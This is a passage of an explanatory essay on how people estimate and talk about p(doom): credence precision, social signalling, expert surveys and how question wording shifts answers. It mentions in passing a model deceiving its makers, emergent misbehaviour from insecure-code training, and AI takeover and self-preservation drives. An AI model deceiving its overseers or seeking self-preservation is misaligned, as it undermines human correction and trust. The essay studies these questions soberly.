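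On this evidence, a researcher who says "somewhere between 1% and 30%" should lose very little credibility compared with one who says "10%". The results also give some support to Ezra Klein's worry about "epistemic status, 60%", since people who admit doubt with a percentage seem to lose almost no credibility. But the advice in these studies concerned ordinary facts and events, not extinction, and on ordinary matters a listener can reasonably assume that the adviser has some data.

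### Rounding and ranges

One reply to the objection is to round figures such as 2.76%. Toby Ord asked readers of his book not to treat his estimates as precise, because he meant only to show "the right order of magnitude". The rounding study of geopolitical forecasts suggests that most people would lose little accuracy by rounding that coarsely.

The Cosmos Institute's writer thinks this is an evasion. If p(doom) is a rough heuristic, people should stop putting it into expected-value calculations, and if it is a serious input to policy, it should meet the standards for such inputs. This demand is too strict, because a rough number can go into a calculation whenever every value in its range gives the same answer. Katja Grace's range of 10–90%, for example, was precise enough for Charles Jones's model of an AI that only brings faster growth.

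For other decisions, an honest range is too wide to help. One reader of Robins's post put his own p(doom) at anywhere from 0.2% to 20%, which is more honest than saying "2.76%". But in Jones's budget model, a government should spend nothing at 0.2% and nearly a quarter of GDP at 2%.

### Two people who say 10%

A range still doesn't show how easily new evidence would change someone's mind. Philosophers call a credence resilient if new evidence would barely change it.

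Suppose two engineers both say that a new kind of valve has a 10% chance of failing each time someone uses it. One has seen ten uses and one failure. The other has seen 1,000 uses and 100 failures. Statisticians can describe their beliefs with beta distributions, written Beta(1, 9) and Beta(100, 900), where the numbers act as counts of failures and successes. The estimate is the number of failures divided by the total. Now both of them watch the valve fail once more:

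- The first engineer goes from 1/10 to 2/11, or 18%.
- The second goes from 100/1,000 to 101/1,001, or 10.1%.

If the valve had worked instead, the first engineer would have dropped to 9.1% and the second would have stayed at almost exactly 10%.

This is only an analogy for p(doom), since extinction isn't a repeated trial. But people receive evidence that bears on the question, such as an experiment in which a model deceives its makers, and can say how much it would change their estimates. Robins's 3% was much more like the first engineer's estimate, because one conversation raised it to 8%.

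Resilience matters when people can delay a decision. Suppose the engineers should scrap the design if the chance of failure is above 15%. If they have to decide today, both should keep it, because both say 10%. If one more test is cheap, the first engineer should run it, since a failed test would change her decision, but for the second it would be a waste of money. Two governments with the same p(doom) could also have good reasons to act differently, and the less certain one might pay for research before it allows anything irreversible. Open Philanthropy was trying to convey resilience when it attached different degrees of robustness to its 10% and 1% floors for transformative AI.

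### Should a credence be a single number?

Both engineers still have a single best estimate. Some philosophers think that people with very poor evidence shouldn't have one. The Cosmos Institute's writer says that Bayesian probability "demands that credences be precise", but Bayesians disagree among themselves about that.

In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. He argues that you should have an exact probability that the next thing out will be toothpaste, even though no exact number may seem right.

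His argument uses two bets, which work with any uncertain event, such as governments signing a treaty on AI by 2030. Bet A loses £10 if they sign and wins £15 if they don't. Bet B wins £15 if they sign and loses £10 if they don't. Anyone who takes both is certain to make £5.

Suppose a woman's credence in the treaty is spread from 10% to 90%, and someone offers her the bets one after the other. Bet A is worth £12.50 on average at 10% and minus £7.50 at 90%, so her credence doesn't require her to take it and she may refuse. The values are reversed for Bet B, so she may refuse that too. If she refuses both, she has turned down a guaranteed £5. A person with a single credence would never do this, because she would refuse A only if she put the treaty at 60% or more, and B only if she put it at 40% or less.

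One could reply that the woman should remember refusing Bet A and take Bet B. Elga answers that a bet she has already turned down no longer affects her money, so it shouldn't decide whether the next one is a good idea.

James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, disagrees in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision* (2010). He compares a person's state of belief to a committee whose members each have an exact credence. Evidence removes members, and when evidence is poor, many remain. If you pick one of them, you claim knowledge you don't have. The same argument could apply to resilience. A third engineer with Beta(0.1, 0.9) would also say 10%, and one failure would raise her estimate to 55%. If you know almost nothing, it is hard to see what entitles you to choose Beta(1, 9) over Beta(0.1, 0.9).

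The two views lead to different decisions about AI. Jones's 29% limit for an AI that also brings longer lives falls inside Grace's range of 10% to 90%. Elga would have her settle on one number in that range and act on it. If she settled on 50%, she should refuse the AI. On Joyce's view, her committee is split, so she needs a further rule. A cautious rule follows the most worried member and refuses. A permissive rule allows any choice that at least one member supports, so a reckless company and a frightened regulator could both claim to be rational. An imprecise credence more accurately describes what most people know about extinction, but anyone who adopts one still has to defend their decision rule.

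### Acting without a number

Some critics of p(doom) still favor caution. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his criticism of AI companies, thinks any honest estimate would have a very wide margin of error. He says the same about the chance that synthetic biology will kill everyone, and thinks the uncertainty is no excuse for failing to take precautions.

The Cosmos Institute's writer lists ways institutions already manage without a headline figure. They fund several approaches at once, start with cheap, reversible measures, set thresholds for observable harms, and demand results before spending more. Governments prepare for pandemics this way. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) develops this position and favors helping society withstand accidents and attacks over restricting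 who can build AI.

Rejecting the number doesn't make these choices neutral, though. In Jones's model, a government that spends nothing is behaving as if the risk were below about a third of 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and one of their readers asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. The same reader thought a policy should help whether the risk is high or negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor's general answer to critics is that people who want to limit others' freedom have to prove their case. This is a principle about government, and someone who thinks the builders of a dangerous machine should have to prove it safe will put the burden of proof on the developers.

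Others argue that people need only a very rough number. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that "even a 1% chance" that people will develop technology within a decade that they can't be confident of surviving is enough to justify precautions and urgent research. "At least 1%" is much easier to defend than "10%", but it is still a claim about probability. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask why it isn't 0.01%, and they point out that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk could justify extreme measures such as stopping AI development.

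Timothy Gowers took a different approach in an October 2026 post. He had agreed to join the advisory panel of Jacob Tsimerman's institute because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, and he wrote the post to find out. He says he is "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular position, and instead sorts arguments into layers. The bottom layer contains the objections everyone thinks of first, the next the standard replies, the next the replies to those, and so on.

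Gowers himself started with a first-layer objection, that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anybody. He relied on it in a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2025, which was recorded but never released. Gowers suspects that his arguments were too basic to interest Yudkowsky. Before writing the post, he read Yudkowsky and Soares's book in a day, and he hoped that readers who dismiss the danger for first-layer reasons would at least learn that answers exist.

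Gowers's layers do part of what Gold asks for, since they give people reasons instead of a percentage. They also distinguish between people who give the same percentage. One person may say 5% because she has never heard the standard reply to her objection, and another because she has worked through several layers and still isn't convinced. Gowers still uses numbers, though. His estimate of eight million lives saved doesn't require a p(doom), since it would be the same whether the risk started at 1% or 30%. But it assumes that mathematicians could lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and he offers no evidence for that figure either.

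## The charge that the numbers are in-group signals

Even a number that nobody can justify reveals something about the person who gives it. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King calls "p(doom)" a shibboleth of the subculture that worries about existential risk. In the Book of Judges, soldiers guarding the river Jordan asked strangers to say "shibboleth", a word chosen for its sound rather than its meaning, because their enemies couldn't pronounce the "sh".

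### Complaints from insiders

King thinks many people who worry about AI now use a high p(doom) to show that they belong, which he says corrupts honest discussion of the probability. He recalls a joke on Twitter that people with too low a p(doom) can no longer join the "EA cuddle pile". He thinks the term also does damage outside this group, because it is easy to mock and makes worried people look like a single group that critics can dismiss as soon as one member makes a bad argument.

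A commenter replied to King that believing AI might well kill everyone is a far stronger in-group signal than any term for it. King answered that most people react to words more than to ideas, and gave the example of people who reject the label "effective altruist" but still try to donate effectively. A reader then said he was one of them. He avoids the label because he associates it with atheism, but he strongly favours slowing down AGI.

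Eliezer Yudkowsky compares p(doom) to an astrological sign. People swap star signs at parties because they think a sign reveals something about its owner, not to keep strangers out. In the thread that *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces, he says swapping p(doom) figures won't help anyone think "in an unpressured way" about the factual questions, which people should consider first, making an overall guess only at the very end. Raemon, who posted the thread on LessWrong, thinks a rough consensus figure can help people who will never study the arguments themselves, but doesn't want anyone to use it to pick a camp or decide which ideas are acceptable.

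Another LessWrong post objects to how people talk about changes in p(doom). For example, after the discovery that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, people announced that this was good or bad news and that their p(doom) had gone down or up. The writer argues that gossip carries very little information, so even if you explain why your number changed, other people will pass on only the direction. He says the number then becomes part of people's identities and loses its connection to the reasons behind it. He suggests spending less than 5% of conversations on p(doom), though he admits he made that figure up.

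One reader replied that he would act very differently if his p(doom) were below 20%, because the main obstacles would be different. That is a good reason to care whether the number is above or below 20%, but a weak reason to announce a change from 70% to 72%.

### Complaints from outsiders

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and Financial Times columnist Tim Harford (2026) writes that forecasts are often small talk, "a kind of cognitive snack food, addictive but hardly nutritious". Others attract attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by advertising the forecasts that came true. Harford also tells of an astrologer who saved his own life with a forecast. Louis XI of France meant to execute him and asked him to predict when he would die. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king.

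Even an accurate forecast may not help people make decisions. Harford mentions a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to what form it would take. Even with an exactly right forecast, the company could have failed to foresee that the power would go into laptops and games consoles. Harford doubts that the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates is a good way into serious conversations about regulating AI.

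He also reports estimates of AI risk made by AI systems, from a project that includes Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his work on superforecasters. The systems put the chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. They have no social standing in the group to protect, but they learned from what people write, so their estimates aren't fully independent of the group's.

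Academic critics look at the community as a whole. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues, treats AI forecasting as one of four practices that hold the community together, along with safety research, prize competitions, and online forums and career advice. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. On this account, someone who gives a p(doom) is both contributing to a body of claims and taking part in a community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that the study found heavy reliance on trust and reputation and a risk that everyone ends up thinking alike, and proposes making researchers document their work so that outsiders can challenge it. How beliefs spread is relevant to how far anyone should trust them, but the study can't show that a p(doom) of 20%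 is too high.

Financial and personal ties add to the pressure. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that researchers in the field often live with, work with and date one another, and that its donors mostly have ties to effective altruism. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, and is also Transformer's main funder. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, says academics used to be as wary of the field as they would be of a stranger trying to convert them. A researcher in the field who came to think the risk was 0.1% might have to explain the change to her employer, her funder and her flatmates.

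The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think some of the signalling is for investors. Religion News Service quotes their view that, for some of the people who sign statements about AI risk, the supposed danger is "a splashy way to hype their power". They name Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run AI companies, and Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI and raises money for it. Tim Tyler made the same complaint in 2010, when the sums were much smaller. It fits people who sell AI better than it fits MIRI, which wants to stop companies building superintelligence. The newsletter of Bender and Hanna's podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, also compares *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, to fan fiction. Readers of fan fiction already know the world of the story, so the writer doesn't have to make it believable to anyone else.

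### How a group's numbers drift together

A group can end up with similar numbers even if everyone in it is honest, partly because people choose whether to join. A member of the forecasting team Samotsvety pointed out that this selection affects the arguments as well as the people. Someone who hears the case for AI risk and thinks the chance is under one in a million will probably do something else rather than spend years writing careful rebuttals. Most of the polished arguments will therefore come from believers, and even a fair-minded reader will find their side stronger. The forecaster compared this to theology, where full-time defenders of Christianity far outnumber full-time critics. He added that this imbalance doesn't make the view false, because defenders of evolution have also compiled long lists of answers to objections.

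In the EA Forum essay that published his remarks, the writer mentions that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area tend to raise their estimates, and takes this as a sign of social pressure. A commenter disagreed. He said that AI killing everyone had sounded like science fiction to him, and that the pressure in the wider world was to laugh at the idea. He had needed friends who would discuss it seriously before he could weigh the arguments. Both effects may be real, and either could explain why someone's estimate rises after a move.

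Deference also makes people's numbers more alike. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* says that "Death with Dignity" received more attention than it deserved because people strongly tend to give Yudkowsky's views weight, and that the same post by someone else would have had nothing like the same effect. Anyone who then counts his followers' numbers as separate opinions makes the same mistake as in the example of the beans in the jar. *In partial defence of p(doom)* concedes that the term encourages this. It also suggests that people may hesitate to hold or share an unusual belief if they can easily see which numbers their friends accept.

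Some people allow for the group's bias by discounting its estimates. One employee of 80,000 Hours described deferring "at a discount" to experts with high numbers and ending up near 5%. If listeners routinely halve what they hear, an expert who wants them to believe 20% has to say 40%. Another commenter saw no sign that experts were exaggerating to offset such discounting, but found the popularity of 5% suspicious. Because the uncertainties span many orders of magnitude, he would have expected some people to say 0.1% or 0.001%, but he hardly ever saw such estimates. He suspected that 5% had become a way of saying "can't rule it out".

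People also drop out when others dismiss their numbers. A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread complained that people will often say the right thing to do is ignore you if your p(doom) is far from theirs. He called this evaporative cooling, after the way a liquid cools as its hottest molecules escape. Suppose five friends put p(doom) at 2%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, which averages 30%. The others tell the friend at 2% that he obviously hasn't read the arguments, and he stops coming. The average is now 37.5%. If the friend at 10% then leaves for the same reason, the average rises to 47%, though nobody has changed their mind. The average falls in the same way at a company where worried people resign.

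### The label "doomer"

The word "doomer" labels people by their p(doom). Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives it, along with "accelerationist" for people on the other side, as an example of the name-calling that has made the online debate tribal. Some accelerationists have called people who want to slow AI down "decels", "psyops" and "basically terrorists".

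One forum post argues that even people who mean no harm should avoid the word "doomer". It sounds like "boomer", which younger people use to dismiss their elders, and people called doomers seldom use the word for themselves. The writer worries most that it turns a belief into an identity. Someone who thinks the risk is 80% on present evidence can change her mind next month, but if she is known as a doomer, changing her mind also means leaving a group. He suggests "AI pessimist" or "people who assign over 80%" instead, and thinks the extra words might be an advantage because they make it slightly harder to talk about people instead of arguments.

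The label "doomer" is also vague. The writer had assumed it meant somebody with a p(doom) above about 80%, but people he asked at a party had different definitions. Scott Alexander used the word for his own side in a March 2023 essay, which the SSC Podcast (2023) carries. The estimates he listed for people who take the risk seriously ran from 2% (Scott Aaronson) to more than 90% (Yudkowsky). The word might cover all of them, so readers can infer very little from it about what any one of them expects.

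Insults sometimes stop being offensive once the people they target adopt them. Rationalists don't seem to mind "rats", for example. "Doomer" may also be losing its force as an insult, since the Atlantic used it in the headline of Matteo Wong's *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025). The writer of the forum post would still object, because a friendly label can make it just as awkward to change your mind.

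### A badge can also be a belief

A statement can show which group you belong to and still be sincere. A vegetarian who says that eating meat is wrong reveals something about her friends and cooking as well as her moral beliefs. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters* says that the number is "definitely not 'an astrological sign' if used correctly", meaning with a clear definition and some reasons. The comparison with astrology also fails in one respect, because a person can revise a probability, unlike a star sign, after reading a good argument.

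Agreement within a group also does not prove that its members are copying one another. Doctors agree that smoking causes cancer because they have seen the same evidence. If the arguments for AI risk are good, people who have studied them should converge on higher probabilities than other people give.

But informed people have not converged very far, as the hundredfold gap in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament showed. People inside the field disagree a lot too. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, whose opposition to the standard views surprised the interviewer. Many of them thought a takeover by misaligned AI was the main threat, but he concluded that outsiders would underestimate how divided the field is on other important questions.

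People can give similar numbers because they honestly reached similar views or because of social pressure, so how they treat their own numbers is more useful evidence than whether the numbers agree. A number that expresses a belief should change with evidence, stay the same in front of different audiences, and affect choices that involve some sacrifice.

### Whether the number moves

Some people do change their p(doom). Liam Robins went from 2.76% to 17.42% in a year. Aaronson's 2% in Alexander's list had become 5–50% by October 2026, although part of that change may come from a different definition of doom. The forecaster who went from 70% to 80% and then down to 60% is the better evidence against the charge, because someone who only wanted to look like a worried insider would have little reason to lower their estimate.

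Changes in people's estimates aren't conclusive, because people may be following their friends. A stricter test is to ask beforehand what would change someone's mind. In one project, researchers brought together two groups who disagreed about the risk, with a typical pair 22.7 percentage points apart. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift people's estimates. For at least half the people in each group, they found a question at least 5–10% as informative as an oracle revealing whether AI causes an existential catastrophe. That is a small effect, but someone using p(doom) purely to signal group membership would have no reason to name any such question.

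A stated probability that doesn't change is harder to interpret. It could be an in-group signal, or it could be a resilient credence, like that of the engineer who had watched the valve 1,000 times.

### Whether it changes with the audience

People have reasons to state numbers both higher and lower than they believe. A LessWrong user, thebigmuscle, thought people had too much incentive to overstate their p(doom) to those who worry less than they do and have no way to check. The first person to reply said the incentive ran the other way, because "I get judged for having a high p(doom)". Both may be right about their own social circles.

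The clearest admission of this kind came from a researcher who wrote, after a 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, that he had twice noticed himself giving unusually low probabilities for transformative AI within ten years. Both times he was talking to someone he thought a high number would put off, though he hadn't lowered it on purpose. Later, in a survey he believed was anonymous, he gave 65% to things he thought respected effective altruists would put at 10%. He felt odd about it, but he gave his real figure.

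Bensinger suspected that public estimates were too low, since a scientist who says "unlikely but worth worrying about" sounds sober and one who says "likely" sounds like a crackpot. His own survey seemed to offer some support, because its results were higher than most estimates that people had published under their names. But another commenter pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower figures than his, so anonymity can't be the whole explanation. All these comparisons also involve different people answering different questions. It would be better to ask one group the same question, with a random half giving their names and the other half answering anonymously. Any difference between the halves would measure how much people change their number when their name is attached to it.

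### Whether anyone pays for it

Growiec and Prettner note that Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei have all mentioned a p(doom) of about 10–25% in interviews and are still developing AI as fast as ever. They could still mean these numbers, although critics conclude that they don't. In Charles Jones's model, a person with a risk aversion of 2 should accept a risk of doom of up to 29% for an AI that brings both faster growth and much longer lives. A company head may also believe that a rival would build the same AI less carefully. If she puts doom at 20% when her own company leads and 25% when it doesn't, she can sincerely believe the 20% and keep building.

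Some researchers don't consider the outcome bad, so a high p(doom) gives them no reason to stop. Jasmine Sun, a writer who goes to Silicon Valley's AI parties and interviews researchers off the record, recalls a man who thought superintelligent AIs deserved the future more than people do. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of the interview, Sun doesn't think this view is common inside the AI companies but says it makes conversations about safety harder.

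Resigning is more persuasive evidence of sincere belief. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic shortly before its planned stock market listing, and presumably gave up a lot of money. But he did it in public, and other worried people admired him for it, so his resignation doesn't fully show whether he acted from belief or from a wish to belong. Private sacrifices would be better evidence. Some people in Katja Grace's circle in Berkeley gave away their savings because they expected money to be useless within a few years.

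Betting does little to show whether people believe their numbers because, as a commenter on the EA Forum thread *stop talking about p doom* pointed out, people who bet on doom don't expect to be alive to collect. Retirement savings could be a better test, but only of high numbers. At 5% interest, £100 grows to £163 in ten years. For someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying out in that time, the expected value is £81, so she has a good reason to spend the £100 now. At a 10% risk the expected value is £147, and at 1% it is £161. Almost nobody would change their pension over that difference, so Evan Hubinger could sincerely believe in his 10% and save much like a colleague who believed in 1%. Someone who expects AI to make everybody rich may also stop saving, so the fact that people in Berkeley gave away their money doesn't prove much about p(doom).

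### Field's survey of 111 AI experts

Field's survey is the best evidence so far on whether people who know more are more concerned. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. They said how well they knew various technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI risk. The least concerned were the least familiar with AI safety ideas. About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different aims will tend to seek things like self-preservation.

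The respondents' answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool, thought others overstated the risks, and expected to be able to switch off a system that misbehaved. People in the other expected AI systems to develop drives of their own. This second group knew more about safety theory but were less likely to work in engineering, and the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

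Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts better would help. That assumes that learning about the ideas causes the concern, but people who are already worried may read more about safety. The quiz also partly measures membership in the community. Yudkowsky coined one of its four safety terms, "coherent extrapolated volition", and people who know it have probably spent time on LessWrong or with people who do.

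The safety researchers' answers are weak evidence of a subculture. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 4.29 on whether some AIs may deserve moral concern, while academics averaged 3.29. People can believe that AI is dangerous without believing that it matters morally, so the danger alone doesn't explain why these researchers hold both views. But the group was very small, and most of its members came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. All its averages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered.

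Field's response rate of 10% is a further problem, and the direction of the bias isn't obvious. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, warns that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an early survey about when AI would match human abilities, because he thought even asking the question was biased and "a waste of time". The researchers then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, to see whether they were more sceptical. Three answered, and all three expected human-level AI sooner than the earlier respondents did on average. This is only mildly reassuring, because the other 25 still didn't answer.

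### The group's own numbers

Three more surveys asked for a probability, and they sampled people already working on AI risk or interested enough to attend a talk about it. One was Bensinger's, and another polled leaders who were about to attend a summit on existential risk in February 2026. The third, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares.

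| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk | The future is drastically worse because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted | 30% | 40% |
| Summit leaders, February 2026 | 59 who let the organisers publish their answers | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |
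| Kestin and Soares, March 2026, before the talk | 89 of about 180 people in the audience | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% | 50.5% |

At least five respondents to Bensinger's survey worked at a single organisation, MIRI, and they averaged 80% on the question in the table. Without them, the mean would fall from 40% to about 35%. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at the leading organisations would give a probability above 10% on a related question, about the harm from too little safety research. Only 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description did.

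Another survey, of 75 people from a similar population, had a mean answer of 23% and a median of 10%, even though it asked about a wider range of AI catastrophes. Only one of the 43 respondents who named their employer worked at MIRI. So the share of MIRI staff explains part of the gap between the two surveys, but by no means all. Bensinger also thought respondents might have given higher answers because they knew he was worried.

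The summit organisers warned that their sample probably leaned towards people who already thought the risks deserved attention. One critic called the exercise an echo chamber, saying the organisers had invited people partly for their views, given them essays by prominent members, polled them, and then reported that leaders agreed. The organisers replied that attendees' votes had decided which essays became prominent and that many people had probably answered before reading them. The essays he objected to were mainly about which risks deserved more money, so they seem less likely to have changed the 25% figure.

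The leaders' answers ranged from 5% to 95%, which is too wide for the group to have one approved number. But nobody was below 5%, so Moshe Vardi's "less than one percent" or Dean Ball's figure of under 0.1% would have stood out. The number therefore separates this group from sceptics quite well, but someone at 10% and someone at 80% can both belong. The leaders' other beliefs weren't closely linked either. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines accounted for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates.

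### What an hour's talk changed

Of the three surveys in the table, only the one by Kestin and Soares questioned the same people twice. One evening in March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk on his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions. People chose one of seven ranges for the probability before and after the event. The median moved from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it.

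| Knew the arguments beforehand | People | Went up | Went down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The high starting point is almost certainly a result of selection, since people who attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unlikely to be a typical audience. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from a large survey of AI researchers in which the median was 5%, although they added the condition that companies proceed largely unimpeded.

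The changes are what you would expect if people were responding to evidence, since newcomers had heard few of the arguments and their credences should have been the least resilient. But newcomers are also the most likely to go along with a confident speaker and a sympathetic room. Their confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, a big increase after an hour on a difficult subject. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to give higher answers, though the polling was anonymous. Soares had a stake in the result, since he was both the speaker and a co-author of the study.

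Before the event, familiarity with the arguments made no significant difference to people's estimates. Afterwards, the people who knew least were the most worried, the reverse of what Field found among AI experts. The fall in the self-described experts' estimates comes from only two people, too few to show that expertise protects anyone from persuasion. A second survey some months later, run by someone unconnected to the book, could show whether the newcomers had learned something or had only been swayed by the mood at the event.

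## How the way of asking changes the estimate

Kestin and Soares added a condition to the AI researchers' question before putting it to their Harvard audience, and replaced the blank space for any number with seven boxes, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". The audience's high starting figure probably comes mostly from who chose to attend, but the boxes could have contributed. Five of the seven cover risks of 20% or more, so someone without a firm view who ticks the middle one has said 40–60%. The boxes also hide very low answers. Anyone in the bottom box counted as 2.5% in the average, at least 250 times Yann LeCun's own figure.

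If a p(doom) measures what someone believes, it shouldn't depend much on how the question is asked. Researchers can test this by randomly splitting a large group and asking each part the same question in different words.

Volunteered figures don't help here, because each person chooses which question to answer. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) sets Evan Hubinger's estimate beside one from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams sounds far more worried, but if he thinks a slowdown is very likely, his unconditional figure could be close to Hubinger's.

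### Four versions of the extinction question

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote in October 2023 to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered. Each respondent randomly received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In a fourth question, all respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

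An earlier version of the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gives the number of answers and the averages for each question.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Said at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
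| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The long-run outcome is "extremely bad", given such machines | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The mean in the second row is 3.2 points higher than in the first, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. It should not be higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end humanity. The 2022 survey found the same pattern, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%. The likely reason is that naming a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine.

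The median doubled from 5% to 10%, which makes the effect look bigger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in responses can move the median from one round number to the next. The share of respondents who said 10% or more rose from 47% to 51%, which was enough to double the median, while the mean rose by only a fifth.

Adding a 100-year deadline barely changed the estimates. The median stayed at 5%, and the mean fell by 1.8 points, which could easily be chance. Respondents may think that nearly all the danger falls within this century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline. In the second case, it would be hard to compare a p(doom) for 2050 with one for 2100.

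The fourth question had the lowest mean, 9%, although almost the same people averaged about 16.6% on the other three. If anything, it should have produced the highest figures, because it assumes that somebody builds the machines and because "extremely bad" could cover more than extinction and disempowerment. Respondents had to divide points among five outcomes listed on the page, which may have led them to give fewer to the extremely bad one.

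Answers to the two kinds of question also moved in opposite directions. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the first extinction question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. An accurate news report could therefore have described AI researchers as becoming less worried or slightly more worried, depending on which question it used.

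### Who answered

With a 15% response rate, worried people may have been more likely to take part. Katja Grace responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents were paid, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. She also works out a worst case, in which the 5% who dropped out were the least worried of all and another 5% skipped the extinction question for the same reason. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the answers she has, which is still 5%.

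Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have joined the survey to spread alarm about AI. So the figure doesn't come from enthusiasts for the subject, though the way the question was asked may have produced it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey's framing of the extinction question, and all four versions did mention extinction to people who might not have raised it themselves.

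### Surveys that asked something else

A University College London survey asked researchers in over 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the answers as "a very different story" from the one about existential risk. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of the 4,260 respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. The survey ran in the summer of 2024, before models that reason at length became common, and only 4% of the people contacted replied.

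These results could describe the same researchers as the 2023 survey, though the two seem to contradict each other. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. One person could put extinction at 5%, say that misinformation worries her most, and expect AI to do more good than harm. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, but when asked for a probability, they judge how likely something is after somebody else has raised it.

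A third approach is to ask whether a catastrophe is plausible. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In the 2023 survey, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%. Part of the gap may be a real difference of opinion, since the two groups came from different fields, but part may come from the wording, since someone who thinks the chance is 5% could reasonably answer yes or no to "plausible".

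The most recent survey of AI researchers asked about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported that more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35% of researchers had said that slower global progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The higher figure fits three years of very fast progress, but the questions are too different to show how much opinion has changed. Support for a slowdown also doesn't reveal a researcher's p(doom), since someone at 2% and someone at 60% could both want one.

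Katja Grace repeated her survey in 2024, but in November 2026 Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, still compared his results with human answers from 2023.

### The same question put to language models

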